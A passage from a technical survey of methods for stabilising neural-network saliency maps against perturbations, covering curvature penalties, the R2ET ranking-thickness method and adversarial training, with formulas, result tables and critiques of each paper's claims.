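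### Results and ablations

On the same four datasets, the new loss raised top-$k$ intersection by 3 to 9 points over IG-SUM-NORM. An ablation, which removes one part of a method to see what it contributes, covered three of the datasets. The table gives top-$k$ intersection under attack.

| Dataset | IG-SUM-NORM | Contrastive term only | Change term only | Both terms | Both, without weighting by score |
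|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 72.5% | 76.6% | 77.9% | 81.0% | 79.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 72.1% | 78.8% | 79.1% | 81.5% | 79.9% |
| Flower | 66.3% | 68.0% | 68.4% | 69.5% | 68.7% |
| GTSRB | 74.0% | – | – | 77.2% | – |

Rank correlation also rose, by 0.01 to 0.05. Accuracy matched that of IG-SUM-NORM on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and rose from 95.7% to 97.6% on GTSRB. On Flower, it was higher by one test image if the test set was the same.

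Each term alone gives about half of the total gain or more, and weighting changes by the original score adds 1 to 2 points. The contrastive term is so small as written that the 4-point gain on MNIST may come from the inner search and the training schedule instead. Training a network with the same search but neither term would show which causes the gain, but the ablation doesn't include this comparison.

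The comparison with RAR has other weaknesses. The baseline figures are identical to those in the 2019 paper. Chen and colleagues describe them as averages over test images, while Sarkar and colleagues report medians, so the two columns may not measure the same thing. Sarkar and colleagues also trained on Flower for 90,000 steps rather than 70,000. The gains of 3 to 9 points are small compared with the effect of the initial weights. When Ivankay and colleagues trained ordinary MNIST networks from seven kinds of random initialisation, accuracy stayed at about 99%, but the top-$k$ intersection of the input-gradient maps ranged from 9% to 27%. For adversarially trained networks it ranged from 11% to 40%.

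The choice of network may matter more than the penalty. Sarkar and colleagues also tested a much larger network, a Wide ResNet. On Flower, adversarial training alone reached 80.8% intersection with this network, against 55.9% for the small ResNet. Their method reached 95.5%, but its accuracy was 90.3%, compared with 93.9% for ordinary training. On GTSRB, their method reached 92.1% intersection, almost the same as the 92.0% that Singh and colleagues published in 2019 for a method that trains the map to resemble the image.

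To check that the new loss had not distorted the maps, Sarkar and colleagues compared them with an ordinary network's maps for the same images. On Flower, the Spearman rank correlation was 0.90 for the new method, 0.80 for RAR and 0.72 for adversarial training. They also asked ten people which of the three methods' maps best matched the object in the image. The new method was chosen 70% of the time on Flower, with RAR chosen the other 30%, but only 40% of the time on MNIST, where RAR and adversarial training each got 30%. With ten people, only the Flower result suggests much of a preference.

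They report that training takes at most 20–25% longer than with RAR. This is consistent with the number of gradients computed on MNIST, which rises from 450 to 550 because the weight update needs three maps of 50 segments each instead of one. On Flower the number rises from 85 to 185, so the reported figure is plausible there only if the GPU computes many of the gradients in parallel.

In 2026, Mehrpanah and colleagues listed RAR and the enhanced regularisers among the explicit penalties whose overhead they wanted to avoid. They investigated whether the learning rate could produce the same effect instead.

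## Lowering curvature with smooth activations, weight decay and a direct penalty

RAR and its successors search for a damaging perturbation of every training image, which makes them slow. In 2020, Dombrowski and colleagues tried to stabilise saliency maps without this search, by training networks whose input gradient varies slowly with the input. They tested weight decay, softplus activations and a penalty on the input Hessian.

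### What the bound depends on

Their starting point is the bound given earlier, in which $H^*$, a ceiling on the Frobenius norm of the Hessian, limits how far the input gradient can move. To use this in training, we need to know what controls $H^*$. For a fully connected network with $L$ layers, whose weight matrices have Frobenius norms $c_1,\dots,c_L$, and an activation function $s$ with $|s'|\le S_1$ and $|s''|\le S_2$, Dombrowski and colleagues prove

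$$\|H\|_F \le \sum_{m=1}^{L} S_2\,S_1^{L+m-2}\,(c_1\cdots c_m)^2\,(c_{m+1}\cdots c_L).$$

Each term of the sum contains the second derivative of the activation function in one layer $m$. Both derivatives with respect to the input pass through layers 1 to $m$, so the weight norms of those layers appear squared. The norm of each later layer appears only once. With a single layer, the formula reduces to the single-neuron bound, $S_2\|w\|^2$.

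The bound is far too loose to certify a real network. One of the paper's trained networks has six layers, softplus activations with β = 10 and an average weight norm of 11.2. If every layer had that norm, the last term of the sum alone would be about $10^{13}$, while the measured Hessian norm was 92. The comparison is rough because the network is convolutional, but a more exact calculation would not close a gap that large. The formula is still a useful guide to what training should reduce.

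Weight decay reduces the norms. At every update it subtracts a small multiple of each weight,

$$w \leftarrow w - \alpha\Big(\frac{\partial \mathcal L_0}{\partial w} + \lambda w\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate, $\mathcal L_0$ the ordinary loss and $\lambda$ the strength of the decay. Because the norms multiply, halving all of them in a six-layer network divides the last term by 4,096.

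Softplus reduces $S_2$, which equals β/4, and leaves $S_1$ at 1. However, a network with β = 10 computes the same function as one with β = 1 whose first-layer weights are 10 times as large and last-layer weights a tenth as large, with the biases adjusted to match. A low β therefore doesn't guarantee low curvature, because training could offset it by rescaling the weights. Dombrowski and colleagues found that weight norms stayed about the same whatever β they trained with, so the networks with low β really were smoother.

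### Softplus during training or afterwards

The 2019 method of Dombrowski and colleagues used softplus only to compute the map. The 2020 method trains the network with softplus from the start, so the map and the prediction come from the same function, and the weights adapt to the smoother activation.

That adaptation matters because softplus has a value of $\ln 2/\beta$ at zero, and this offset grows from layer to layer. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, calculate that $n$ softplus functions applied in succession turn an input of 0 into $\ln(n+1)/\beta$. For 50 layers and β = 1 that is 3.9, where ReLU would give 0. Weights trained with ReLU do not correct for this offset, which is probably one reason the ResNet-50 of Mehrpanah and colleagues fell to chance accuracy when they swapped the activations after training. Srinivas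 and colleagues remove the offset by subtracting $\ln 2/\beta$ from the function. As β approaches 0, their centred version approaches the straight line $x/2$, while ordinary softplus goes to infinity.

Many current networks are already smooth. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes smooth activations as the norm in modern architectures, and tests vision transformers with GELU and an EfficientNet with SiLU. The second derivative of GELU peaks at about 0.8, the same as softplus with β of about 3.2, and that of SiLU peaks at 0.5, the same as softplus with β of 2. Switching such a network to softplus would lower its curvature only if β were below the matching value.

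### Estimating the Hessian norm

Neither weight decay nor softplus measures the curvature of the network during training. The third method does, and adds it to the loss:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_0 + \zeta\sum_{x}\|H(x)\|_F^2,$$

where the sum runs over the training images and $\zeta$ sets the strength. Computing $H$ exactly would take 3,072 backward passes for a single CIFAR-10 image. *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations* (2022) includes the exact norm among its baselines but uses it only on three tabular datasets, where inputs have few features.

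Dombrowski and colleagues estimate the norm from random directions instead. They draw a vector $v$ with independent standard normal entries, compute the input gradient $\nabla f(x)$ and take its dot product with $v$. This gives a single number, and differentiating it with respect to the input gives $Hv$, at the cost of one more backward pass. The squared length of $Hv$ has the right average:

$$\mathbb E\,\|Hv\|^2 = \sum_{i,j,k}H_{ij}H_{ik}\,\mathbb E[v_jv_k] = \sum_{i,j}H_{ij}^2 = \|H\|_F^2,$$

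because $\mathbb E[v_jv_k]$ is 1 when $j=k$ and 0 otherwise.

In the two-neuron softplus example, where $H$ had 2.35 twice on its diagonal, the exact value is 11.0. A draw of $(1.2,-0.4)$ gives 8.8 and a draw of $(0.3,-1.6)$ gives 14.6. The estimate is much more accurate in a real network. Dombrowski and colleagues found an average error of 6% with a single draw per image, which suggests that the curvature is spread over many input directions. If it were all in one direction, a single-draw estimate would be wrong by half or more on average.

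Training with the penalty requires a third derivative, because $Hv$ already contains two derivatives with respect to the input and the optimiser must then differentiate its squared length with respect to the weights. Srinivas and colleagues describe this as chaining the model's whole computational graph at least three times. The estimator removes the factor of 3,072, but each training step still takes several times as much computation as an ordinary one.

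### Zero second derivatives in ReLU networks

The penalty has no effect when applied to the logits of a ReLU network. For a given image, each ReLU unit either passes its input through unchanged or outputs zero. As long as no unit switches between the two, the logit is a linear function of the image, so its gradient is constant and its Hessian is zero. The gradient jumps at the boundaries where a unit switches, but a training image almost never lies exactly on one. The computed penalty is therefore zero for every image, as is its derivative with respect to every weight, and the network trains as if the penalty were absent. Gradient-based attacks on the saliency map fail for the same reason.

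Dombrowski and colleagues therefore apply the penalty only to softplus networks. In their theory, they treat the second derivative of ReLU as a Dirac delta, an infinitely narrow spike with an area of 1 at ReLU's kink at zero. Each kink crossed on a path from one image to another adds a finite jump to the gradient. For paths with constant output, they derive a limit on the gradient's total change that depends only on the weight norms and the number of kinks crossed. Weight decay also lowers this limit, which gives a reason to use it for ReLU networks as well.

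Another way round the problem is to differentiate the training loss instead of the logit. Wang and colleagues penalise the largest eigenvalue of the loss's input Hessian, which is the curvature in its most curved direction. Inside one linear region of a ReLU network with cross-entropy loss, that Hessian is

$$J^\top\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^\top\big)J,$$

where $J$ holds the input gradients of all the logits and $p$ the class probabilities. With two classes it becomes $p(1-p)\,gg^\top$, where $p$ is now the probability of one class and $g$ the gradient of the difference between the two logits. Its largest eigenvalue is $p(1-p)\|g\|^2$. Training can lower this by shrinking the gradient or by making the prediction more confident, and neither of these smooths the kinks where the map jumps. In a ReLU network, a penalty on the loss's curvature is therefore really a penalty on gradient size.

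### The experiment on CIFAR-10

Dombrowski and colleagues trained the same small network, with four convolutional and two fully connected layers, on CIFAR-10 under 145 combinations of settings. To test each trained network, they added Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and compared the input-gradient maps before and after. The standard deviation of the noise was 0.5%, 1% or 2.5% of the range of pixel values, or about 1, 3 or 6 on a scale of 0 to 255. Accuracy falls only mildly at these levels. They summed the absolute gradient over the three colour channels, so a change in the gradient's sign alone does not change the map.

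The table shows each remedy on its own, with similarity measured by Pearson correlation. The penalty needs a smooth activation, so its rows use softplus with β = 10.

| Remedy | Setting | Accuracy | Correlation, 0.5% noise | 1% noise | 2.5% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ReLU) | – | 85.8% | 0.73 | 0.57 | 0.32 |
| Weight decay (ReLU) | λ = 0.00005 | 86.4% | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.36 |
| | λ = 0.0005 | 88.6% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.45 |
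| | λ = 0.005 | 86.1% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| | λ = 0.01 | 81.4% | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Softplus | β = 10 | 85.6% | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| | β = 5 | 85.6% | 0.88 | 0.73 | 0.39 |
| | β = 1 | 85.6% | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.61 |
| | β = 0.5 | 84.5% | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.67 |
| Hessian penalty | ζ = 10⁻⁷ | 85.7% | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| | ζ = 10⁻⁶ | 85.7% | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| | ζ = 10⁻⁵ | 85.6% | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
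| | ζ = 10⁻⁴ | 84.1% | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| | ζ = 10⁻³ | 82.4% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| | ζ = 10⁻² | 80.1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

The Hessian penalty helped most. At the strongest noise, weight decay and softplus can each roughly double the correlation, to 0.62 and 0.61, without lowering accuracy more than a fraction of a point below the unprotected network's. The penalty reaches 0.84 at the same accuracy, and almost none of that improvement comes from using softplus with β = 10. Beyond ζ = 10⁻⁵, each further gain in stability comes with a loss of 1 to 2.5 points of accuracy, and the last increase in ζ doesn't improve stability.

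Structural similarity rose and mean squared error fell as each remedy became stronger, in line with the correlations. Laplace noise gave nearly the same results as Gaussian noise. With salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels fully black or white, all three remedies still helped, but softplus and the penalty helped less. This fits the theory, because the Hessian approximation and the penalty both describe small changes to the input, while salt-and-pepper noise changes individual pixels by a large amount.

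Other attribution methods benefited too. In a network that combined all three remedies (λ = 0.0005, β = 10, ζ = 10⁻⁶), the correlation at 2.5% noise rose from 0.53 to 0.82 for integrated gradients and from 0.32 to 0.73 for the input gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network by fixed rules, was already at 0.91 and rose to 0.98.

The result for each setting comes from a single trained network, and some runs clearly went wrong. For example, with λ = 0.01 and β = 10, accuracy was 64% at ζ = 10⁻⁷ but 80% at the stronger ζ = 10⁻⁶. Differences of a point or less between neighbouring rows could easily be due to chance.

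The larger limitation is that the test uses random noise. The paper calls the noisy images "adversarially perturbed", but it didn't search for the perturbation that changes the map most. Random noise is also the disturbance that this penalty fits best. For small Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared change in the gradient is $\sigma^2\|H\|_F^2$, which is the penalty multiplied by a constant. How much an attacker can change the gradient depends instead on the largest eigenvalue. A network with curvature 1 in each of 100 directions has the same Frobenius norm as one with curvature 10 in a single direction, but an attacker can change the gradient ten times as much in the second. Wang and colleagues did test their eigenvalue penalty under attack, in the comparison with IG-NORM described earlier, and it made integrated gradients only modestly more stable than ordinary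 training did.

### Whether the remedies add up

Dombrowski and colleagues recommend combining all three methods, but their results support this more for accuracy than for stability. The next table varies only the weight decay, with softplus fixed at β = 5 and the penalty at ζ = 10⁻⁵.

| Weight decay λ | Accuracy | Correlation, 2.5% noise | Average weight norm | Average Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
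| 0 | 85.9% | 0.83 | 21.9 | 7.9 |
| 0.00005 | 86.2% | 0.84 | 18.3 | 8.0 |
| 0.0005 | 87.8% | 0.83 | 10.0 | 7.0 |
| 0.005 | 85.3% | 0.71 | 4.7 | 3.5 |
| 0.01 | 78.2% | 0.68 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Moderate weight decay adds about two points of accuracy and leaves stability unchanged, while strong weight decay makes the maps less stable. Lowering β also adds little once the penalty is strong. Without weight decay and at the same ζ, the correlation is between 0.82 and 0.84 for every β from 10 down to 0.5. With the weakest penalty, ζ = 10⁻⁷, lowering β from 10 to 1 still raises the correlation from 0.60 to 0.69. The remedies can partly replace each other, and a user who can apply the penalty needs weight decay mainly for accuracy.

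In the last two rows, the Hessian norm falls by more than half, but the maps become less stable. This seems odd at first, because the bound would lead one to expect the opposite.

### Gradient size and curvature

The bound limits the absolute change in the gradient, but correlation, like a viewer looking at a heat map, ignores the map's overall scale. Joo, Jeong and colleagues (2022), in *Towards More Robust Interpretation via Local Gradient Alignment*, show why this matters. If we multiply a network's logits by 0.1, the Hessian shrinks by a factor of 10, and so does the gradient. The predicted class and the normalised map stay exactly the same. For a small step of length $\epsilon$, they show that the change in the gradient's direction satisfies

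$$\tfrac12(1-\cos\theta)\;\lesssim\;\epsilon\,\frac{\|H(x)\|_F}{\|\nabla f(x')\|},$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the gradients at $x$ and at the nearby point $x'$. The ratio of curvature to gradient size is what counts. Strong weight decay probably shrank the gradients in the table even more than it shrank the Hessian, which would explain the less stable maps.

A penalty on gradient size alone can favour exactly the wrong function. Compare $f(x_1,x_2)=10x_1+10x_2$ with $g(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, and move the input from $(0.1,0)$ to $(0,0.1)$.

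| | Gradient before | Gradient after | Squared gradient size | Squared Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | (10, 10) | (10, 10) | 200 | 0 |
| $g$ | (0, 0.1) | (0.1, 0) | 0.01 | 2 |

The map of $f$ never changes, while the map of $g$ turns by 90 degrees. The curvature penalty is lower for $f$, but the gradient penalty is 20,000 times higher for $f$ than for $g$. The curvature penalty can also be misleading, because scaling a function down lowers the penalty without changing how far the map turns. For example, $0.01\,x_1x_2$ has a squared Hessian norm of only 0.0002, but its map still turns by 90 degrees.

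In practice the two penalties overlap more than this example suggests. Srinivas and colleagues argue that earlier work which penalised gradient size also lowered the Hessian unintentionally, and their experiments support this. In their 2026 comparison, Mehrpanah and colleagues use the name "explicit curvature regularisation" for a penalty on the squared size of the input gradient, and it made maps more stable. Scaling down also has a limit, because the prediction loss favours confident outputs and a network with tiny logits cannot produce them. This may be why the plain Hessian penalty worked as well as it did on CIFAR-10.

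In 2022, two groups proposed ways to remove the dependence on scale. Joo and colleagues penalise both the angle and the distance between the gradients at $x$ and at a randomly shifted copy of $x$. They keep the distance term because the angle alone would let the gradient shrink almost to nothing at the edge of the neighbourhood and then point the opposite way just beyond it. The penalty needs no Hessian, so it can detect a kink between the two points, and it takes little enough computation that they could train on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They report much more stable maps on ImageNet-100 and CIFAR-10 without a significant loss of accuracy.

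Srinivas and colleagues define curvature as the ratio of the Hessian's largest stretch to the size of the gradient, and prove that the curvatures and slopes of the individual layers bound it. They let the network learn a separate β for each activation layer and penalise those values, while rescaling the weight matrices so that no convolutional or fully connected layer can magnify its input. The penalty contains no derivatives with respect to the input, so training needs only the usual single backward pass. They report more stable gradients than in standard networks at similar accuracy, using a fraction of the computation that adversarial training needs.

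## Keeping the top-ranked features on top

Curvature penalties limit how much the saliency map as a whole can change, but many people look only at the few features with the highest scores. Even a small change in the map can put a different feature on top. Suppose a saliency map scores three features for a credit model's decision, and two different small changes to the input alter the scores as follows.

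| | Savings | Income | Age | Distance from original | Top feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original map | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | – | savings |
| After change A | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.03 | income |
| After change B | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.57 | savings |

Change B moves the map 20 times as far as change A but leaves savings on top. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Ranking Explanations*, give examples from trained networks in which the map that moved farther also kept more of its top features. For one row of tabular data, a perturbed map 2.4 away from the original kept the same top three features, while one 1.1 away kept only two of them. For one image, a map 0.10 away kept 92% of the top 50 pixels, while one 0.07 away kept 36%.

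R2ET (Robust Ranking Explanation via Thickness) trains networks to keep the top $k$ features ranked ahead of the rest. *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, by Chen, Guo and colleagues, presented the full version at NeurIPS in 2024. This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who developed RAR.

Change A is arguably harmless, because savings and income matter almost equally before and after it. But it is a problem when someone reports only the top feature. R2ET is designed to remove such near-ties during training.

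### Explanation thickness

Let $I_i(x)$ be the score of feature $i$, here the derivative of the predicted class's probability with respect to that feature. We number the features from the highest score to the lowest on the original input, and write $h_{ij}(x) = I_i(x) - I_j(x)$ for the gap between two of them. To push a feature out of the top $k$, an attacker has to make the gap between that feature and some lower-ranked feature negative.

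Thickness is the average gap in the neighbourhood of the input:

$$\Theta_{ij}(x) = \mathbb E_{x'\sim D}\int_0^1 h_{ij}\big(x+t(x'-x)\big)\,dt.$$

The perturbed input $x'$ comes from a distribution $D$, which could be random noise or the results of an attack. The integral averages the gap along the straight line from $x$ to $x'$. With $n$ features, the top-$k$ thickness averages $\Theta_{ij}$ over all $k(n-k)$ pairs of a top-$k$ feature and a lower-ranked one.

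The average gap can be large even when one gap is narrow. In the original map above, with $k=1$, savings leads income by 0.02 and age by 0.48, so the average gap is 0.25. A map of $(0.40, 0.30, 0.30)$ has an average gap of only 0.10, but its narrowest gap is five times as wide as the original map's. At equal curvature, its top feature would be harder to displace.

Chen and colleagues also define a version that measures how often the order holds instead of how wide the gap is. Gradient descent cannot use it, because its value jumps when two features swap and is otherwise flat. But their published thickness figures appear to use this version, since an ordinary network on the Adult dataset has a thickness of 0.99, although its typical scores never exceed about 0.14.

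### The training loss

Training on thickness directly would take two backward passes for every point on every line. With 10 perturbed inputs and 10 points on each line, that is 200 passes per training example. R2ET instead uses a lower bound that depends only on the original input. Write $\delta = x'-x$, with length at most $\epsilon$, and let $H_i$ be the $i$-th column of the input Hessian. A first-order expansion of the gap gives

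$$\int_0^1 h_{ij}(x+t\delta)\,dt \;\approx\; h_{ij}(x)+\tfrac12\,\delta^\top(H_i-H_j) \;\ge\; h_{ij}(x)-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|H_i-H_j\|.$$

Training can raise this bound by widening the gap or by making the two columns more alike. Making them identical for every pair would force all entries of the Hessian to be equal, as *Provable Robust Saliency-based Explanations*, an earlier version of the paper, points out. R2ET therefore penalises the whole Hessian. This works because $\|H_i-H_j\|$ is never more than $\sqrt2$ times the norm of $H$. The loss is

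$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{cls}} \;-\; \lambda_1\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}h_{ij}(x) \;+\; \lambda_2\,\|H(x)\|,$$

where $\mathcal L_{\text{cls}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss. The $\lambda_1$ term rewards wide gaps between the top features and the rest. The $\lambda_2$ term penalises curvature, which R2ET estimates by comparing the gradient at $x$ with the gradient a tiny step away.

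The double sum simplifies to $n\,S_{\text{top}} - k\,S_{\text{all}}$, where $S_{\text{top}}$ is the total score of the top $k$ features and $S_{\text{all}}$ is the total of all scores. When the scores add up to 1, as in the normalised maps used for MNIST, the gap term only rewards putting a larger share of the attribution on the top $k$ features.

R2ET takes its feature ranking from the previous training iteration and uses no outside information about which features should be on top. The gap term therefore reinforces whichever features already rank highest.

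The experiments compare four versions:

- R2ET uses both terms. In practice, it compares features on either side of the cut-off with the $k$-th feature instead of using every pair.
- R2ET-mm also uses both terms, but pairs features just above the cut-off with features just below it, where the gaps are narrowest.
- Each of these also has a gap-only version, which leaves out the curvature term.

### Why low curvature is not enough

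Chen and colleagues prove that features $i$ and $j$ keep their order for every input change shorter than

$$\frac{h_{ij}(x)}{\max_{x'}\|H_i(x')-H_j(x')\|}.$$

In the two-neuron softplus network from the first section, the top feature changed at every β because lowering β shrinks the gap between the two features' scores along with the curvature. At β = 10, the gap is 0.245 and the denominator is at most 3.54, so the top feature stays on top for any move shorter than 0.069. The scores become equal at a distance of 0.071. At β = 1, the curvature and the gap are both a tenth as large, and the scores still become equal at 0.071.

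The two features tie in this way because their weights are equal. If the weights are unequal, smoothing can remove curvature and still leave a gap between the features. Training with the gap term favors unequal weights.

Multiplying all the scores by a constant changes the training loss but not the ratio. For example, doubling every score doubles the gaps, which lowers the gap term without making the ranking more stable. Training on the ratio would avoid this, but Chen and colleagues found that such training was less stable and had more difficulty converging. They describe the ratio as a certified guarantee against all attacks, but certifying a particular input requires knowing the largest curvature difference anywhere in its neighbourhood, and they report no such values for their networks.

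### What "for free" covers

R2ET can skip adversarial training's inner search for the worst perturbation because a formula approximates it. To first order, the perturbation of length $\epsilon$ that points opposite to $H_i$ lowers $I_i$ the most, by $\epsilon\|H_i\|$. Chen and colleagues use this to derive an equivalence between their loss and a form of adversarial training.

The equivalence is loose because it assumes that the gradient changes linearly and lets the attacker use a separate perturbation for each pair of features, while a real attacker has to choose one for all pairs. The proof also replaces the largest column norm of the Hessian with the norm of the whole matrix, on the grounds that both reach zero together, but training does not bring either to zero.

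The method adds computation to training but not to making the maps. The paper counts two extra backward passes per training step, compared with 40 search steps per example in RAR and its successors. A full training step needs a forward pass and a backward pass to the input at each of two nearby points, then a backward pass through all of these to the weights. A curvature penalty alone needs the same passes, so the gap term adds almost no computation only for someone who would use that penalty anyway. The gap-only versions need one input gradient instead of two. The paper gives no training times.

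Choosing the two weights, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, takes further runs. Each has six candidate values, so a full grid would take 36. Chen and colleagues tried fewer combinations by either reusing the value that worked best for each term on its own or setting the two weights equal. They also picked the final models by how stable their top features were on validation data, and measuring that stability requires running an attack.

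R2ET can also fine-tune a network that has already been trained. With at most 10 further passes through the data, the standard gap-only version kept 100%, 100% and 98% of the top eight features under attack on three tabular datasets. These results matched or beat those from training the same version from scratch for up to 300 passes.

### What the stability theorems guarantee

The numerical result concerns an attacker who succeeds as soon as any one of the $k(n-k)$ gaps turns negative, but does not know which gap is the easiest target. Chen and colleagues treat each gap as a separate objective and give an algorithm that tries to lower all of them together. It approximates the gaps by linear functions within a small radius and looks for a step that lowers them while keeping the predictions nearly constant. If the real decrease falls too far short of the approximation, it shrinks the radius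 and tries again. They prove that the algorithm stops after at most

$$\Big\lceil (h_{\text{up}}-h_{\text{low}})\,\frac{\kappa}{\epsilon^2}\Big\rceil$$

steps, where $h_{\text{up}}$ and $h_{\text{low}}$ are the largest and smallest values any gap can take, $\epsilon$ is now the algorithm's tolerance, and $\kappa$ depends on its settings and on the smoothness of the network.

The paper argues that wider gaps make attacks harder because they raise this number. But the number is an upper limit on the attacker's work, so an attack can still succeed at the first step. On images and graphs, nearly every attack did swap a pair of features in its first round. The theorem also assumes that the gaps are bounded and change smoothly with the input, but the basic networks for MNIST and the graphs use ReLU, whose gradient jumps.

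The statistical result concerns random perturbations. It compares the expected share of feature pairs that end up in the wrong order with the share whose gap on the original input is smaller than a margin $u$. The probability that the former exceeds the latter by $\epsilon$ or more is at most

$$2\,\mathcal N\!\left(\mathcal F,\tfrac{\epsilon u}{8}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{2m\epsilon^2}{\chi}\right), \qquad m=k(n-k).$$

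The covering number $\mathcal N$ measures how varied the possible saliency maps are, and it falls as the margin grows, which is the argument for wide gaps. $\chi$ grows with the dependence between pairs. All the scores come from one network and one input, so nearly all pairs may depend on each other. If so, $\chi$ is close to $m$, and for $\epsilon = 0.1$ the bound is at least 1.96, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. The theorem also requires perturbations that preserve the salient features, which comes close to assuming the conclusion.

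### Results by data type

Chen and colleagues tested the networks with a ranking attack they designed, ERAttack, which minimises the same sum of gaps that R2ET maximises. For maps whose scores add up to 1, this is the same as lowering the total score of the original top $k$ features, as Ghorbani and colleagues' top-$k$ attack does. They also used a distance attack, which maximises the squared distance between the maps. Of the 78 networks tested, 31 kept at least 90% of their top features under the distance attack but only 13 did under ERAttack, so testing with the distance attack alone would have overstated the robustness of many networks.

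The table gives the top-$k$ intersection under ERAttack as a percentage, with $k=8$ for tabular data and $k=50$ for other data. The best rival is the most stable network trained without R2ET.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Best rival | R2ET | R2ET-mm | Gap only | Gap only, mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (tabular) | 87.6 | 97.4 (softplus) | 92.1 | 87.8 | 97.5 | 93.5 |
| Bank (tabular) | 83.0 | 95.4 (softplus) | 80.4 | 75.1 | 100.0 | 95.8 |
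| COMPAS (tabular) | 84.2 | 99.5 (softplus) | 92.0 | 82.1 | 91.0 | 95.3 |
| MNIST (image) | 59.0 | 85.2 (Hessian penalty) | 85.7 | 85.3 | 82.8 | 81.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (image) | 66.5 | 77.1 (Hessian penalty) | 75.0 | 78.0 | 67.3 | 77.7 |
| ROCT (image) | 71.9 | 78.9 (Hessian penalty) | 79.3 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 77.3 |
| ADHD (graph) | 45.5 | 59.4 (adversarial) | 71.6 | 58.8 | 60.7 | 64.2 |
| BP (graph) | 69.4 | 75.0 (Hessian penalty) | 71.5 | 73.8 | 70.9 | 72.4 |

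Some version of R2ET has the highest figure on six of the eight datasets. On Adult, MNIST and ROCT, it leads by half a point or less, and the paper marks none of these three leads as statistically significant. Comparing the best of four versions with each rival also gives R2ET an advantage. According to the earlier version of the paper, the team tried two forms of the gap term and reported the better result.

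The tabular datasets have only 16 to 28 features, so two unrelated maps would share 29% to 50% of their top eight by chance. On these datasets, the gap term helps and the curvature term often hurts. On Bank, both versions with the curvature term did worse than ordinary training. The perfect score on Bank came from a weak classifier. Chen and colleagues measure accuracy by AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect classifier has an AUC of 1. The ordinary Bank network reached 0.64.

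Softplus did best on COMPAS, and its advantage was larger when only the top two features counted. It kept both features every time on all three tabular datasets, while on COMPAS R2ET kept 79% of them and the standard gap-only version kept 84%. The argument for R2ET fits best when an explanation reports only one or two features, but switching the activation function to softplus worked better in that case.

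On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the Hessian penalty alone gives most of the improvement, and the gap term adds at most a point. The MNIST task is also narrower than usual. The network trains on 2,400 pairs of 3s and 8s to judge whether two images show the same digit.

ROCT contains retinal scans of about 771×514 pixels, but the features in this test are 512 neurons near the network's output, so the test does not show that R2ET works for pixel maps of that size. The distance attack did more damage than ERAttack to every version of R2ET on this dataset. Under the more damaging of the two attacks for each network, the four versions of R2ET kept between 60% and 71% of their top neurons, compared with 72% for ordinary training and 78% for the Hessian penalty.

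The graphs represent brain networks, and the features are connections between regions. R2ET's largest lead in the table is on ADHD, where it scores 12 points higher than adversarial training. But its AUC there was 0.717, below the paper's stated minimum of 0.74 for reported ADHD models, while the ordinary network's was 0.766. R2ET-mm met that minimum with an AUC of 0.759, and its score of 58.8% is almost the same as the Hessian penalty's 58.2% at an AUC of 0.762.

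R2ET-mm's result on BP is better than it looks in the table. The Hessian penalty kept more of the top features, 75.0%, but its AUC of 0.658 was below the stated minimum of 0.67. R2ET-mm kept 73.8%, about 4 points more than ordinary training, and had the highest AUC of any method, 0.689.

### Other attribution methods

Chen and colleagues trained R2ET on input gradients and also attacked SmoothGrad and integrated-gradients maps of the same networks. They state that R2ET and its variants were consistently the most stable with every method. Their results on MNIST and the graphs support this, but on Adult with integrated gradients, the ordinary network kept 72% of its top features, while the four versions of R2ET kept only 54% to 57%.

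On MNIST, a user could get most of the benefit without retraining by switching from input gradients to integrated gradients. The switch raised the share of top pixels that the ordinary network kept from 59% to 83%, close to the 86% that R2ET reached with input gradients. Each integrated-gradients map used 100 gradients, however, so R2ET would still save computation for someone who needs many maps.

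### Does thickness predict robustness?

For the R2ET network on COMPAS, the number of attack steps before the first swap had a correlation of 0.89 with the input's thickness and 0.06 with the Hessian norm. On the images and graphs, the first swap comes almost at once, so Chen and colleagues counted the steps until top-$k$ intersection fell below 80%. This count's correlation with thickness was 0.77 on MNIST, 0.64 on ADHD and 0.50 on BP, while its correlation with the Hessian norm was between 0.04 and 0.13.

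Part of this correlation is built in, because these thickness values are measured along the path towards an attacked input, so a ranking that holds through more of the attack has a higher thickness almost by definition. When thickness was measured under random noise instead, the correlation fell to 0.31 on COMPAS and MNIST, 0.28 on ADHD and 0.11 on BP, where the Hessian norm did slightly better. Thickness therefore summarises the result of an attack well, but is much less useful for predicting that result without running the attack.

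Chen and colleagues compared R2ET with adversarial training that used a single attack step, to keep training times similar. This version often did worse than ordinary training. They did not run RAR or its successors because those take too long to train. No other group seems to have published a test of R2ET, so it is still unknown whether its rankings are more robust than those of the slower methods.

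## Adversarial training and feature-map smoothing

In the comparisons so far, adversarial training served mainly as a baseline. Its loss doesn't include saliency maps, but it still makes them much more stable. In March 2026, Bhusal and colleagues studied its effect on maps more closely and found that it worsened one measure of stability. They added a small smoothing block to the network to correct this.

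### The objective and a training step

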